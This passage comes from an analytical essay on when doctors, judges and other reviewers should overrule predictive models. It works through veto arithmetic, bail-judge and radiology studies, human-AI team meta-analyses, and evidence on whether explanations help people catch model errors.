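The result is not secure, though, because models trained on X-rays from the same research project, the Osteoarthritis Initiative, can also yield nonsensical results. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024), in *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, trained simple networks to predict from knee X-rays whether a patient avoided beer or refried beans. Medical Independent (2025) reports AUCs of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. Dartmouth Health, where Schilling is a surgeon, says these predictions have no medical basis and attributes them to unintended patterns in the data. *Artificial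 stupidity or logimorphism* notes that the networks' predictions were also accompanied by spurious maps of the image regions that supposedly mattered.

If a network can predict from a knee X-ray whether a patient eats beans, its success at predicting pain needs further support, and Pierson's team provided some. Their network still predicted pain when they compared patients of the same race or income, and they found no sign that its predictions depended on where patients had joined the study. Among patients with equal pain at the start, those predicted to have more pain were more likely to be in severe pain later. The team still doesn't know which features of the knee the network uses, and says other researchers need to repeat the work on different patients.

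It is reasonable to want stronger evidence for the bean prediction than for the pain prediction, because damage inside a knee can hurt, while nobody knows how eating beans would show up on an X-ray. Plausibility helps in deciding how thoroughly to check a prediction. But Pierson's team still needed to check the pain prediction, because a plausible claim can also rest on a shortcut.

A familiar pattern can also be wrong, as it may have been in the donor-kidney study by Pollack and colleagues. A reviewer used to refusing kidneys from donors with acute kidney injury would accept a model that predicts refusals and veto one that treats those kidneys as usable. Recent studies suggest that refusing these kidneys is a mistake, in which case the veto would waste usable organs.

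### The arithmetic of a veto

These cases show that implausible outputs are sometimes wrong and sometimes right, so whether to overrule them depends on how often each happens. Suppose a model answers yes or no in 1,000 cases and gets 950 right. Reviewers then flag the outputs they find implausible.

If premise 3 were true, the reviewers would flag correct and incorrect outputs at the same rate. At a rate of 10 per cent, they would flag 95 correct outputs and 5 errors. Five per cent of the flagged outputs would then be wrong, the same as for the model as a whole, so the flags would not help find errors.

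Now suppose the reviewers flag 40 per cent of the errors but still only 10 per cent of the correct outputs, which comes to 20 errors and 95 correct outputs. About 17 per cent of these 115 flagged outputs are wrong, compared with 3.4 per cent of the others. Premise 3 is false for these reviewers, because a flagged output is about five times as likely to be wrong as an unflagged one.

But if the hospital reverses every flagged output, it fixes 20 errors and creates 95 new ones, so accuracy falls from 95 per cent to 87.5 per cent. If it instead gives each flagged case a further test that is always right, it fixes the 20 errors and creates none, and accuracy rises to 97 per cent. The reviewers' doubts justify checking a flagged output, but not reversing it without further evidence.

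To find out when reversal pays, call the model's accuracy *p*, the share of errors that reviewers flag *e*, and the share of correct outputs they flag *c*. Reversing the flagged outputs fixes (1 − *p*) × *e* of all cases and spoils *p* × *c* of them. So it improves accuracy only if

*e* / *c* > *p* / (1 − *p*).

For a model that is right 95 per cent of the time, the right-hand side is 0.95 / 0.05, or 19. Reviewers must flag errors more than 19 times as often as correct outputs, and these reviewers manage four times. Here is how the same reviewers would do with models of different accuracy:

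| Model's accuracy | Ratio needed | Flagged outputs that are wrong | Accuracy after reversing them | Accuracy after a conclusive test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 | 120 of 190 | 75% | 82% |
| 80% | 4 | 80 of 160 | 80% | 88% |
| 95% | 19 | 20 of 115 | 87.5% | 97% |
| 99% | 99 | 4 of 103 | 89.5% | 99.4% |

These reviewers would do some good by reversing a weak model's outputs whenever they seem absurd. As the model improves, the same habit does more damage, even though the reviewers are as perceptive as before. Reversal does even worse when there are more than two possible answers, because rejecting a wrong diagnosis doesn't supply the right one. Real reviewers may well be worse than these, and how people veto in practice is a separate question.

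The rule depends on the model's accuracy at the task and place where people use it. Suppose developers measure 95 per cent accuracy on a test set that shares a shortcut with the training data, but the model is right only 80 per cent of the time at a new hospital. The ratio reviewers need there is 4 rather than 19. Someone who quotes the measured accuracy to silence a doubtful doctor assumes that the test was sound, which may be what she doubts.

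A further test has to be more accurate than the model on the flagged cases. The model is right about 95 of the 115, or 83 per cent. If a second test is right 90 per cent of the time on both kinds of case, following it fixes 18 errors and creates 9 or 10, a small gain. If it is right only 80 per cent of the time, it fixes 16 and creates 19. A second opinion from a colleague who shares the reviewer's assumptions might not meet this standard.

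Whether to test also depends on the burden of testing. The hospital runs 115 tests to correct 20 errors, so even a conclusive test is worth running only if its burden is less than about 17 per cent of the harm that one error does. Another scan easily meets that condition when the error is a missed cancer. A parole board has no comparable test, because the only way to find out whether a prisoner will reoffend is to release him.

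### When one error is worse than the other

So far, every error has counted the same. If wrongly reversing a correct output does harm *R*, and leaving an error in place does harm *M*, reversal pays only if

*e* / *c* > [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × (*R* / *M*).

Suppose each of the 1,000 outputs classified a patient as safe to send home, and that sending a sick patient home is ten times as bad as admitting a healthy one. The ratio needed then falls from 19 to 1.9, which the reviewers exceed. If doctors admit all 115 flagged patients, they admit 95 who didn't need to stay in hospital and 20 who did. Patients are better off overall, even though accuracy still falls to 87.5 per cent.

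If the outputs had instead been to admit each patient, the ratio needed would be 190. Reversing the flagged outputs would free 20 beds and send home 95 people who needed care. So when an output seems absurd, a hospital could sensibly let a doctor override it to admit a patient but not to send one home.

Doctors should overrule the model's asthma rule even though most of the patients would survive at home. Using the invented figures from earlier, 20 of every 100 asthma patients would die if sent home, and 5 would die under usual care. Treating all 100 in hospital prevents 15 deaths and doesn't change the outcome for the other 85, so there are fewer than six hospital stays that make no difference to the outcome for each life saved.

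The cautious direction is harder to identify in a criminal court. A judge who jails a defendant because the model's low score seems absurd may prevent a crime or imprison someone who would have committed none. People disagree about how many needless detentions one prevented crime is worth, and no one can apply the formula without choosing *R* and *M*.

### The broken leg

Defenders of human judgment often cite an example that the psychologist Paul Meehl gave in the 1950s. A formula gives a professor a 90 per cent chance of going to the cinema tonight. Then his doctor reports that the professor has just broken his leg. A sensible person would discard the formula's prediction, however accurate it had been for other professors.

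This is a good reason to overrule a model, but it has little to do with plausibility. The prediction seemed reasonable before the accident. The doctor overrules it because she knows a fact about this case that wasn't among the formula's inputs. Someone who overrules it because the professor "doesn't seem like a film person" has no such fact, and the formula may already have used whatever gave that impression.

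The veto rule explains why the broken-leg example is so convincing. Suppose the formula predicts that 1,000 professors will go to the cinema, and 900 do. Reversing the predictions the doctor flags improves accuracy only if she flags errors at more than 9 times the rate at which she flags correct predictions. If five of the professors have broken legs and all five stay at home, she flags 5 per cent of the errors and none of the correct predictions, so she would meet any threshold. She fixes only five of the 100 errors but creates no new ones. She would do much worse if she also reversed predictions for professors with colds or bad moods.

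When a doctor wants to veto an output, a hospital can apply this distinction by asking her which fact was missing from the model's input. She might say that the blood pressure cuff had slipped, or that the patient stopped taking his medicine yesterday. Staff can check either claim, and if the same kind of fact comes up often, developers can add it to the model's inputs. A radiologist who disagrees based only on the X-ray the network was given may still be right, but she should ask for another test before reversing the output.

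The doctors who objected to the asthma rule were somewhere in between. They had no private information about any one patient, because the model's data already included who had asthma. But they knew that asthma patients as a group had gone straight to intensive care, which the records did not show. At first they may only have felt that the rule was absurd. Their objection became a good reason to overrule the model once they could say what the records had left out.

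## What happens when people overrule a model or refuse to use it

People who overrule a model usually think they have information it lacks, like the doctor who knew about the professor's broken leg. Studies in courts, hospitals and laboratories have found that a minority of these people do beat the model, but in most of the studies the average person would have made fewer mistakes by accepting its outputs.

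### Formulas against experts

The oldest evidence comes from comparisons of experts with simple formulas. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes two ways to make a prediction from the same facts about a person. In the clinical method, an expert considers the facts, sometimes with colleagues, and forms a judgment. In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure such as an equation produces the prediction. In a 1954 book, Meehl had reviewed about 20 comparisons of the two methods on outcomes such as whether a parolee stayed out of jail, and at most one favoured the experts.

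William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 such studies in 2000. Meehl later said, in a passage Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, that no more than 5 per cent of them found the expert's informal judgment more accurate than the statistical method. In many of the others, the two did about equally well. Grove and Lloyd conclude in *Meehl's contribution to clinical versus statistical prediction* that Meehl's verdict held up very well for half a century.

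An expert who predicts less accurately than a formula could still be useful as a reviewer who sees the formula's outputs and changes only the ones that look wrong. Most of the studies didn't test this, because the expert and the formula worked separately. Even a poor forecaster might be good at spotting the formula's worst mistakes, especially if she had information it lacked. But when Sawyer reviewed studies in 1966 where the experts had extra information, such as interviews, he still found no evidence in their favour. An interview leaves an expert with many impressions, but few are as decisive as learning that someone the formula expects to go to the cinema has a broken leg.

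### Bail judges

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines real cases in which 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city overruled a scoring program. The judges decide whether a defendant is released or jailed until trial. By law, they must consider only the risk of misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested again. The program adds up points for facts such as the number of prior arrests and recommends release or detention, but the judges are free to ignore it. In 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020, they rejected 12 per cent of its recommendations for release and 54 per cent of its recommendations for detention.

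It is hard to tell whether these vetoes were mistakes, because some outcomes are missing. If a judge releases a man the program would have detained, court records show whether he came back for trial, but if she detains a man the program would have released, nobody can find out whether he would have come back.

The researchers got around this by using the court's shift system, which matched judges with defendants almost at random. The judges therefore saw similar groups of defendants, but some released more of them than others. As an invented example, suppose that among defendants whose scores fall below a certain cutoff, judges who release 80 per cent see misconduct from 12 per cent of those released, while judges who release 90 per cent see it from 13.5 per cent. Extending the line to 100 per cent gives an estimate of 15 per cent if the court released the whole group, as the program would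 with that cutoff. The researchers repeated this for many cutoffs, then compared each judge with the program at the cutoff that would release the same share of defendants as she did.

Comparing a judge with the program at the same release rate separates poor predictions from a tolerance for risk. A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the program does, but releases more of them, will see more misconduct, and this method doesn't count that against her. She does worse than the program only if the defendants she releases commit more misconduct than the same number chosen by the program.

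On average, the judges picked the wrong people to release. Misconduct among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the program had made the decisions at the same release rates. Because the judges released 83 per cent of defendants, about 20 more people committed misconduct for every 1,000 cases, with just as many people in jail. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the program. Nearly 70 per cent would have done better by choosing at random which recommendations to reject.

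The other 10 per cent, or about six judges, did better than the program. They had about as much experience as their colleagues and rejected recommendations about as often for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have differed in how they used information the program didn't have, such as a note about mental illness. To check this, the researchers built a second model that predicted the judges' decisions from the program's inputs alone. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, so whatever else they considered was helping them, while the other judges did worse than the model of theirs.

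The weaker judges also let one case affect later ones. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the study, reports that after they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent felony while on release, their release rate for other defendants fell by about 12 percentage points within two work periods. The better judges' rate barely moved after such cases. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more to mental health, drug use and ability to pay.

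This complicates the idea that people should name a missing fact before they veto an output. The weaker judges, for example, gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses. Such a judge could truthfully say that the program had ignored a defendant's address and still be wrong to detain him because of it. The court would also need to check whether the fact predicts misconduct.

The court also could not easily reserve vetoes for the six good judges. The researchers can estimate what share of judges beat the program, but their estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the good ones reliably. All the estimates depend on extending the line correctly, though the results were similar when the researchers drew it in several different ways. Angelova and colleagues reported the same main findings in the 2025 journal version of the study.

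Overruling a model has worked better elsewhere. At a US hotline for reports of child maltreatment, a software fault gave staff some incorrect risk scores, which researchers later compared with the correct ones. Staff were less likely to follow the incorrect scores. They could check the family's records and the caller's account themselves, which gave them separate grounds to doubt a score that didn't fit.

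### Radiologists with an AI's advice

In an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. They showed the radiologists some X-rays alone, some with an AI program's estimates of how likely each condition was, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. The program, a neural network trained on about 250,000 X-rays, had no access to clinical histories.

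Some of the true answers were missing here too. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, and doctors tend to order further tests only for patients they already suspect are ill. The researchers therefore asked five experienced chest specialists to assess every patient, and counted a condition as present if their average estimate of its likelihood was above 50 per cent. This gives an answer for every patient, whatever the original doctor decided. But a program would be marked wrong for detecting something real that specialists miss, as might have happened to the network that predicted knee pain.

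The program was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists by the panel's standard. Yet seeing its estimates didn't make the radiologists more accurate on average, even though their own estimates moved about 18 per cent closer to the program's. Its estimates improved accuracy when they clearly indicated that a condition was absent, but reduced it when they were uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure, but made those who had been confident that nothing was wrong less accurate. These gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

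Agarwal and colleagues think the radiologists gave the program's estimate too little weight compared with their own, and wrongly treated it as independent evidence even though both estimates came from the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist thinks a disease is as likely as not, and then sees a shadow that raises the odds to 3 to 1. If an unrelated blood test also favours the disease by 3 to 1, she should multiply the two to get odds of 9 to 1, or a 90 per cent probability. But if the program favours the disease by 3 to 1 because of the same shadow, its estimate adds almost no new information, and she should stay close to 3 to 1, or 75 per cent.

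A person who combined the two sources correctly would have had an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the program alone. Because the radiologists in the experiment didn't, the researchers calculate that a hospital would do best to leave most cases either to the program alone or to a radiologist who hasn't seen its output. Doctors in the United States, however, typically use approved programs as advice and make the decision themselves. A newer program might well be more accurate than the one in the experiment, which dates from 2019, but a radiologist could still count the same shadow twice, once from the image and once from the program's output.

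### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that each measured people alone, an AI alone, and the two together. To compare different tasks, it divided each gap in performance by the spread of the scores, so a gap of 5 points counts as 0.5 if a typical score is 10 points from the average. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse by 0.23 than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. In over 95 per cent of these systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's recommendation.

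The result depended on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, combining them improved on people alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made things worse by 0.54. One research team in the sample had used the same design, with an equally accurate AI, for several tasks, including these two:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
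| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. People who know birds can often tell when the AI has misidentified one, but someone who is right about hotel reviews only 55 per cent of the time has little basis for choosing between the AI's opinion and her own.

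If that is right, vetoes will do more harm as models improve, because more tasks will be like the hotel-review task. This fits the veto rule, under which reviewers must meet a higher standard when the model is more accurate.

Comparing the combination with "the better of the two" is a little unfair to the combination. The researchers could see which had scored higher in each experiment, whereas a hospital has to choose in advance, and luck will sometimes have inflated the higher score. But luck matters most when people and the AI are closely matched, so it can't easily explain the combination's large loss when the AI was clearly better.

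Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text or images, using results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The margins of error overlap with those of the earlier study, so the loss hasn't clearly grown, but more capable systems haven't removed it.

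These newer figures need some caution because AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the human authors checked only 30 papers at each stage. The averages also mix clinical medicine with software engineering and creative work, and speed with accuracy. The figures make it less likely that the older pattern came only from weak models, but a hospital can't use them to predict how its own doctors would do with a current model.

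### A reply to London

The most accurate model may not save the most lives if doctors often ignore or misuse its outputs. The philosophers Joshua Hatherley, Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard make this argument against London, who called a blanket preference for simpler models a lethal prejudice, and they think the same of a blanket preference for accuracy.

They first argue that a patient's outcome depends on how people respond to a model's output, as well as on whether the output is right. A correct sepsis warning does nothing for a patient whose doctor dismisses it. They then argue that people are more likely to reject or misuse a model they can't follow, citing research suggesting that people tend to reject a model if they are experts in the field, have seen it make mistakes, or find it opaque. Doctors using a black box would often meet all three conditions. It follows that a less accurate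 model that doctors understand may sometimes be better for patients.

Some invented figures show how this could happen. Suppose an opaque model is right in 92 per cent of cases, but doctors follow it in only 60 per cent. An interpretable model is right in 88 per cent, and doctors follow it in 95 per cent. When doctors don't follow a model they decide for themselves, and are right 75 per cent of the time. For 10,000 patients, the results are:

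| | Opaque model | Interpretable model |
|---|---|---|
| Cases where doctors follow the model | 6,000 | 9,500 |
| Right decisions in those cases | 5,520 | 8,360 |
| Cases where doctors decide for themselves | 4,000 | 500 |
| Right decisions in those cases | 3,000 | 375 |
| All right decisions | 8,520 | 8,735 |

The less accurate model leads to 215 more right decisions. This counts against premise 2 of the argument for accuracy, that the opaque model leads to the fewest serious errors. London could accept the result, since he wants hospitals to test models in trials that measure what happens to patients, and such a trial would reveal that doctors were ignoring one of the models. But someone who chose between these models by comparing their accuracy, 92 with 88, would choose the one that leads to fewer right decisions.

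The calculation assumes that doctors are equally likely to reject a model's output whether it is right or wrong. So 320 of the 4,000 outputs they reject from the opaque model are errors, the same 8 per cent as in the model as a whole. If doctors were better at spotting errors, and their 4,000 rejections included 600 of the model's 800 errors, the 6,000 outputs they followed would include only 200. If they were still right in 75 per cent of the cases they decided themselves, they would make 8,800 right decisions in total, and the opaque model would do better than the alternative.

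Doctors might also be better at choosing which of the interpretable model's outputs to reject, because they can see its reasons. In the best case, all 500 outputs they rejected would be errors. They would then make 9,175 right decisions, nearly as many as the 9,200 they would make by always following the opaque model. This would be a much better reason to choose the interpretable model than its popularity. But seeing the model's reasons may not help doctors in this way. Most of the bail judges did worse than chance at choosing which recommendations to reject, even though they could see how the program worked.

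### Whether people follow models they understand

The example depends on the gap between 60 and 95 per cent, and no study here found a gap like it. The bail program is about as readable as a model can be. It adds up points, the court trained the judges in the scoring, and a report lists every factor. The judges still rejected more than half of its recommendations to detain someone. The radiologists, by contrast, moved towards the estimates of a neural network they couldn't understand. Neither study compared a readable model with an opaque one for the same task, so the judges might have rejected an opaque model even more often. But a hospital can't assume that doctors will follow a model in 95 per cent of cases just because they understand it.

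In the best-known experiments on refusing to use a model, from 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to make forecasts, such as how well a business student would do based on her application. Participants could earn money for accuracy, and chose whether to rely on a statistical model's forecasts or on a person's, usually their own. Some first saw how far off the model's forecasts were. They were less likely to choose the model than people who hadn't seen this, even when they had seen it do better than the person. Dietvorst and colleagues called this algorithm aversion, and found that people lost confidence in a model faster than in a person who made the same mistake. The experiments didn't vary how readable the model was.

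Participants lost confidence in the model after seeing it make mistakes, which complicates Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard's argument. In the worked example, the interpretable model makes 12 mistakes in every 100 cases and the opaque model makes 8. If seeing mistakes makes doctors stop using a model, they might abandon the interpretable one sooner. But a doctor may forgive a mistake more easily if she can see what caused it.

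A court can also change how often judges follow a model without changing the model. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. In *Who decides?*, an account of this research, McKay (2025) points out that judges' decisions changed even when the program's predictions stayed the same. Albright suggests that a recommendation reduces judges' liability for mistakes. A hospital could similarly promise to support doctors who follow a validated model, but those doctors might then also follow it when they have good reason to think it is wrong.

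### Accommodating the preference or correcting it

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard argue that designers may have to accommodate doctors' preference for interpretable models if it is widespread enough, even if it is a prejudice. This is sensible advice for a company selling software to doctors, but a hospital has more options because it trains and supervises them. In the worked example, switching to the interpretable model gains 215 right decisions. If the hospital instead persuaded doctors to follow the opaque model in more than about 73 per cent of cases, up from 60, the opaque model would be the better choice. If doctors always followed it, they would make 465 more right decisions than with the interpretable model. The hospital could reasonably use the interpretable model while finding out whether persuasion works.

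Accommodating the preference permanently is harder to defend, because the harm falls on patients, who may not share the preference. Hatherley and his co-authors mention a citizens' jury study in which people were less likely to put interpretability above accuracy in healthcare than in other settings.

A hospital should check that doctors are wrong to reject a model before trying to correct them. A radiologist who refuses to use a network because it has never been tested on her hospital's images has a good reason, and training her to trust it would make things worse. The hospital should test the model locally and show her the results. If she still rejects outputs she has no reason to doubt, the hospital can fairly call that algorithm aversion.

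Training doctors to use a model has had mixed results, even when they are willing. Agarwal and colleagues gave their radiologists written instructions, a video, figures on the program's accuracy, and 50 example patients with its outputs. The radiologists had to pass a comprehension test before they began. Afterwards, only 16 per cent of those surveyed thought the program was inaccurate. But its advice didn't improve their average accuracy, because they didn't know how much weight to give it in each case. Longer practice with feedback might teach them that, but the experiment didn't test it.

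Giving people a little control over a model's outputs has worked better, at least in the laboratory. In 2018, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey offered people a model that predicted students' test scores. People were much more likely to use it if they could adjust its forecasts, and they made better forecasts as a result. Participants who could move a forecast by only a few percentiles were about as willing to use the model as those who could move it further.

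The limit also caps the damage, because someone who can move a forecast by two percentiles can't make it worse by more than two. A doctor who can cancel an alarm has no such limit. A hospital could create one by letting her move a patient's risk score by only a few points before the computer compares it with the alarm threshold, so that she could change only borderline decisions. If the hospital has set the threshold where the expected harm from a missed case is about equal to that from a false alarm, changing these decisions would do little harm on average. However, the 2018 experiments didn't involve treatment decisions, and doctors might not be satisfied with so little control.

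A more radical option is to stop asking people to review outputs they are bad at reviewing. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, though this result was exploratory and could reflect other features of those experiments. A hospital could let a program clear the X-rays it is most confident are normal and have radiologists read the rest without seeing its estimates. Nobody would then have to decide whether to follow the program on a particular X-ray. But no doctor would look at the X-rays the program cleared, so nobody could overrule it if it cleared one wrongly.

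## Whether explanations earn the trust they produce

Many developers hope that explanations will help people recognize a model's wrong outputs and overrule them. A doctor who can read why a program suspects sepsis might follow it only when the reason is sound. Explanations that worked this way would save lives, and a hospital could count those lives when comparing models. But an explanation may also make the doctor more willing to follow the program without making her better at noticing its mistakes.

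### Trust and warranted trust

A user trusts a model to the extent that she is willing to rely on it, and the model is trustworthy to the extent that it deserves that reliance. People may refuse to use a trustworthy model after seeing it make one mistake, as in algorithm aversion, or follow a poor model because it sounds confident. Trust is warranted when a user relies more on models that are right more often, and follows a larger share of a model's right outputs than of its wrong ones.

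Suppose a model answers yes or no about 1,000 patients and is right about 800 of them. A doctor either follows each output or gives the opposite answer. These invented figures compare two sorts of explanation:

| | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Informative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs she follows (of 800) | 720 | 760 | 760 |
| Wrong outputs she follows (of 200) | 120 | 160 | 80 |
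| All outputs she follows | 840 | 920 | 840 |
| Her right decisions | 800 | 800 | 880 |

With the persuasive explanations, she follows 80 more outputs, but half of those are wrong, so she makes no more right decisions than before. With the informative ones, she follows the model as often as before but makes 80 more right decisions, because she follows more of the correct outputs and fewer of the wrong ones. A hospital that measured trust by how often she agreed with the model would pick the persuasive explanations.

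### Whether people insist on explanations

Defenders of interpretable models often say that the public won't accept decisions nobody can explain. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies of this claim with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. In one, 170 people read about 20 uses of AI and rated from 1 to 5 how important it was for each to be explainable, "even if it performs accurately". The median rating was 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organising pictures. In another, 261 people rated models that were right 60, 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time. Explanations mattered slightly less to them when the model was more accurate, but the average rating was at least 3.72 at every level of accuracy, where 3 meant "moderately important".

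These people didn't have to give anything up to get an explanation. Two further studies, with 112 and 1,344 people, made them choose by moving a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. The average answer favoured accuracy in both studies, and slightly more so when the stakes were high, though the effect of stakes was tiny in the larger study, at about 0.06 of a standard deviation. Higher stakes had also made people rate explanations as more important. These results are compatible, because someone can want both accuracy and explanations more when more is at risk and still prefer to give up explanations first.

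The ends of the slider are so extreme that the result is hard to apply. An AI that is not at all accurate is useless however well it explains itself, so almost anyone would avoid that end. A hospital is more likely to choose between models that are right 92 and 88 per cent of the time, and we can't tell from the slider whether people would give up those four points for a better explanation. Participants also read that a more accurate AI makes fewer mistakes, and Nussberger and colleagues admit that the word "mistakes" may have pushed people towards accuracy. Even so, the average answer was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, so many people probably leaned towards explanation.

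People may also act differently from how they answer surveys. Nussberger and colleagues cite an experiment in which people avoided relying on a joke recommender that seemed opaque to them, even though they knew it picked jokes better than humans do.

Citizens' juries give people more time to consider the choice, and they hear from experts before they vote. In February 2019, two juries of 18 people each met for five days, one in Manchester and one in Coventry, as van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) report in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*. They considered three imaginary systems for each of four tasks. The more accurate a system was, the less anyone could explain it. The 36 jurors voted like this:

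| System | Stroke diagnosis | Kidney transplants | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate than experts, full explanation | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| As accurate as experts, partial explanation | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| More accurate than experts, no explanation | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

For the two medical tasks, at least 31 of the 36 jurors chose the most accurate system. One juror compared a kidney match to winning the lottery, where the winner doesn't need to know the order in which the balls were drawn. For recruitment and criminal justice, most jurors gave up some accuracy for an explanation. They thought that feedback could help a rejected applicant improve or an offender change, and that there was not necessarily one best person for a job. Some also doubted the data. One said accuracy mattered less in criminal justice because the data were "so subjective anyway". That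 juror was partly questioning whether the accurate system was really accurate, which is different from valuing an explanation more than accuracy.

The jurors also heard from different kinds of witness for different tasks. They heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and someone who supports people after a stroke for the medical tasks, but the witnesses for the other tasks were recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems rather than be judged by them. Hearing from a defendant or a rejected applicant might have changed some votes. The two juries also disagreed about recruitment, with 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors choosing the middle system and the Manchester jurors splitting evenly among all three.

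Doctors may want explanations more than their patients do, since doctors have to answer for their decisions and a patient may mainly want the right diagnosis. Van der Veer and colleagues mention a survey in which 88 per cent of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI, though the physicians weren't asked how much accuracy they would give up for it.

For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025) interviewed 20 people who work with AI in finance and asked them to rank accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance with regulations, cost and speed. They conclude that accuracy and compliance are preconditions for using a system, while ease of understanding determines whether staff adopt it. One interviewee, who certifies AI systems, said that a product nobody could explain would never get approval. Another had built a credit model and tried to defend it with charts from SHAP,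 a post hoc method that estimates how much each input raised or lowered a score. His colleagues were used to regression coefficients and couldn't follow the charts, so he sorted the inputs by hand into simple categories they recognised.

Twenty interviews can't establish how common these views are, and most of the interviewees worked for European institutions, which face strict rules. But the interviews give a reason not to treat demand for explanations as proof that explanations improve decisions. A bank may need an explanation to satisfy a regulator or win over its own staff even if the explanation never helps anyone spot a bad loan.

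### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Many experiments seem to show that explanations improve decisions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the AI in these experiments was usually much more accurate than the people it was helping. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51 per cent of the time, the AI alone 87 per cent, and people with the AI and its explanations 75 per cent. When the AI is that much better, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their score, including an explanation that makes them no better at noticing errors.

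Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as an average person. They asked 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Some people saw only the AI's answer and a confidence figure. Others also saw highlighted words or written reasons. People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations to the confidence figure brought no significant improvement. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so people made fewer errors when the AI was right and more when it was wrong. These results are close to the middle column of the invented table.

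In a pilot study, this effect was weaker when the researchers highlighted the evidence on both sides. If a beer review started with praise and ended in disgust, highlighting only the praise made it easy to stop reading too soon. The researchers then tried showing both sides only when the AI's confidence in its answer was low. People seemed to follow the AI slightly more selectively, but they were not significantly more accurate than with the other kinds of explanation.

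A mistake about a beer review does little harm, and professionals might be more careful. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested hospital clinicians in a randomised experiment published in JAMA in 2023. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely each was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw an AI's predictions with explanations, and 231 saw them without. The explanations highlighted the parts of a chest X-ray that had influenced the AI.

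Some of the predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia, whatever else was wrong with them. Its explanations highlighted areas that reveal low bone density, which is a sign of age and not of pneumonia. A clinician who understood the highlighting had good reason to reject the prediction. On their own, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. The AI changed their accuracy by these amounts, in percentage points:

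| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations seem to have recovered only about a fifth of the accuracy that clinicians lost by following the biased model, and even that gain could be due to chance. The 95 per cent interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so a moderate benefit is still possible. But most of the harm remained even though the highlighting was a nearly ideal warning. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* quotes Jabbour as saying there is "still a lot to be done" to develop better explanation tools.

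The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time without AI, 87.7 per cent with an AI's prediction, and 88.5 per cent when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced it. The last increase was not statistically significant. The surgeons worked through the conditions in a fixed order, so practice could account for some of the improvement. The reviewers judged that only eight of the studies they examined, fewer than one in six, had a low risk of bias.

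Experiments that report a benefit don't always test whether people catch the AI's errors. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, the advice was always correct. Anyone who agreed with every output would have scored perfectly, so the experiment can't distinguish an informative explanation from a persuasive one.

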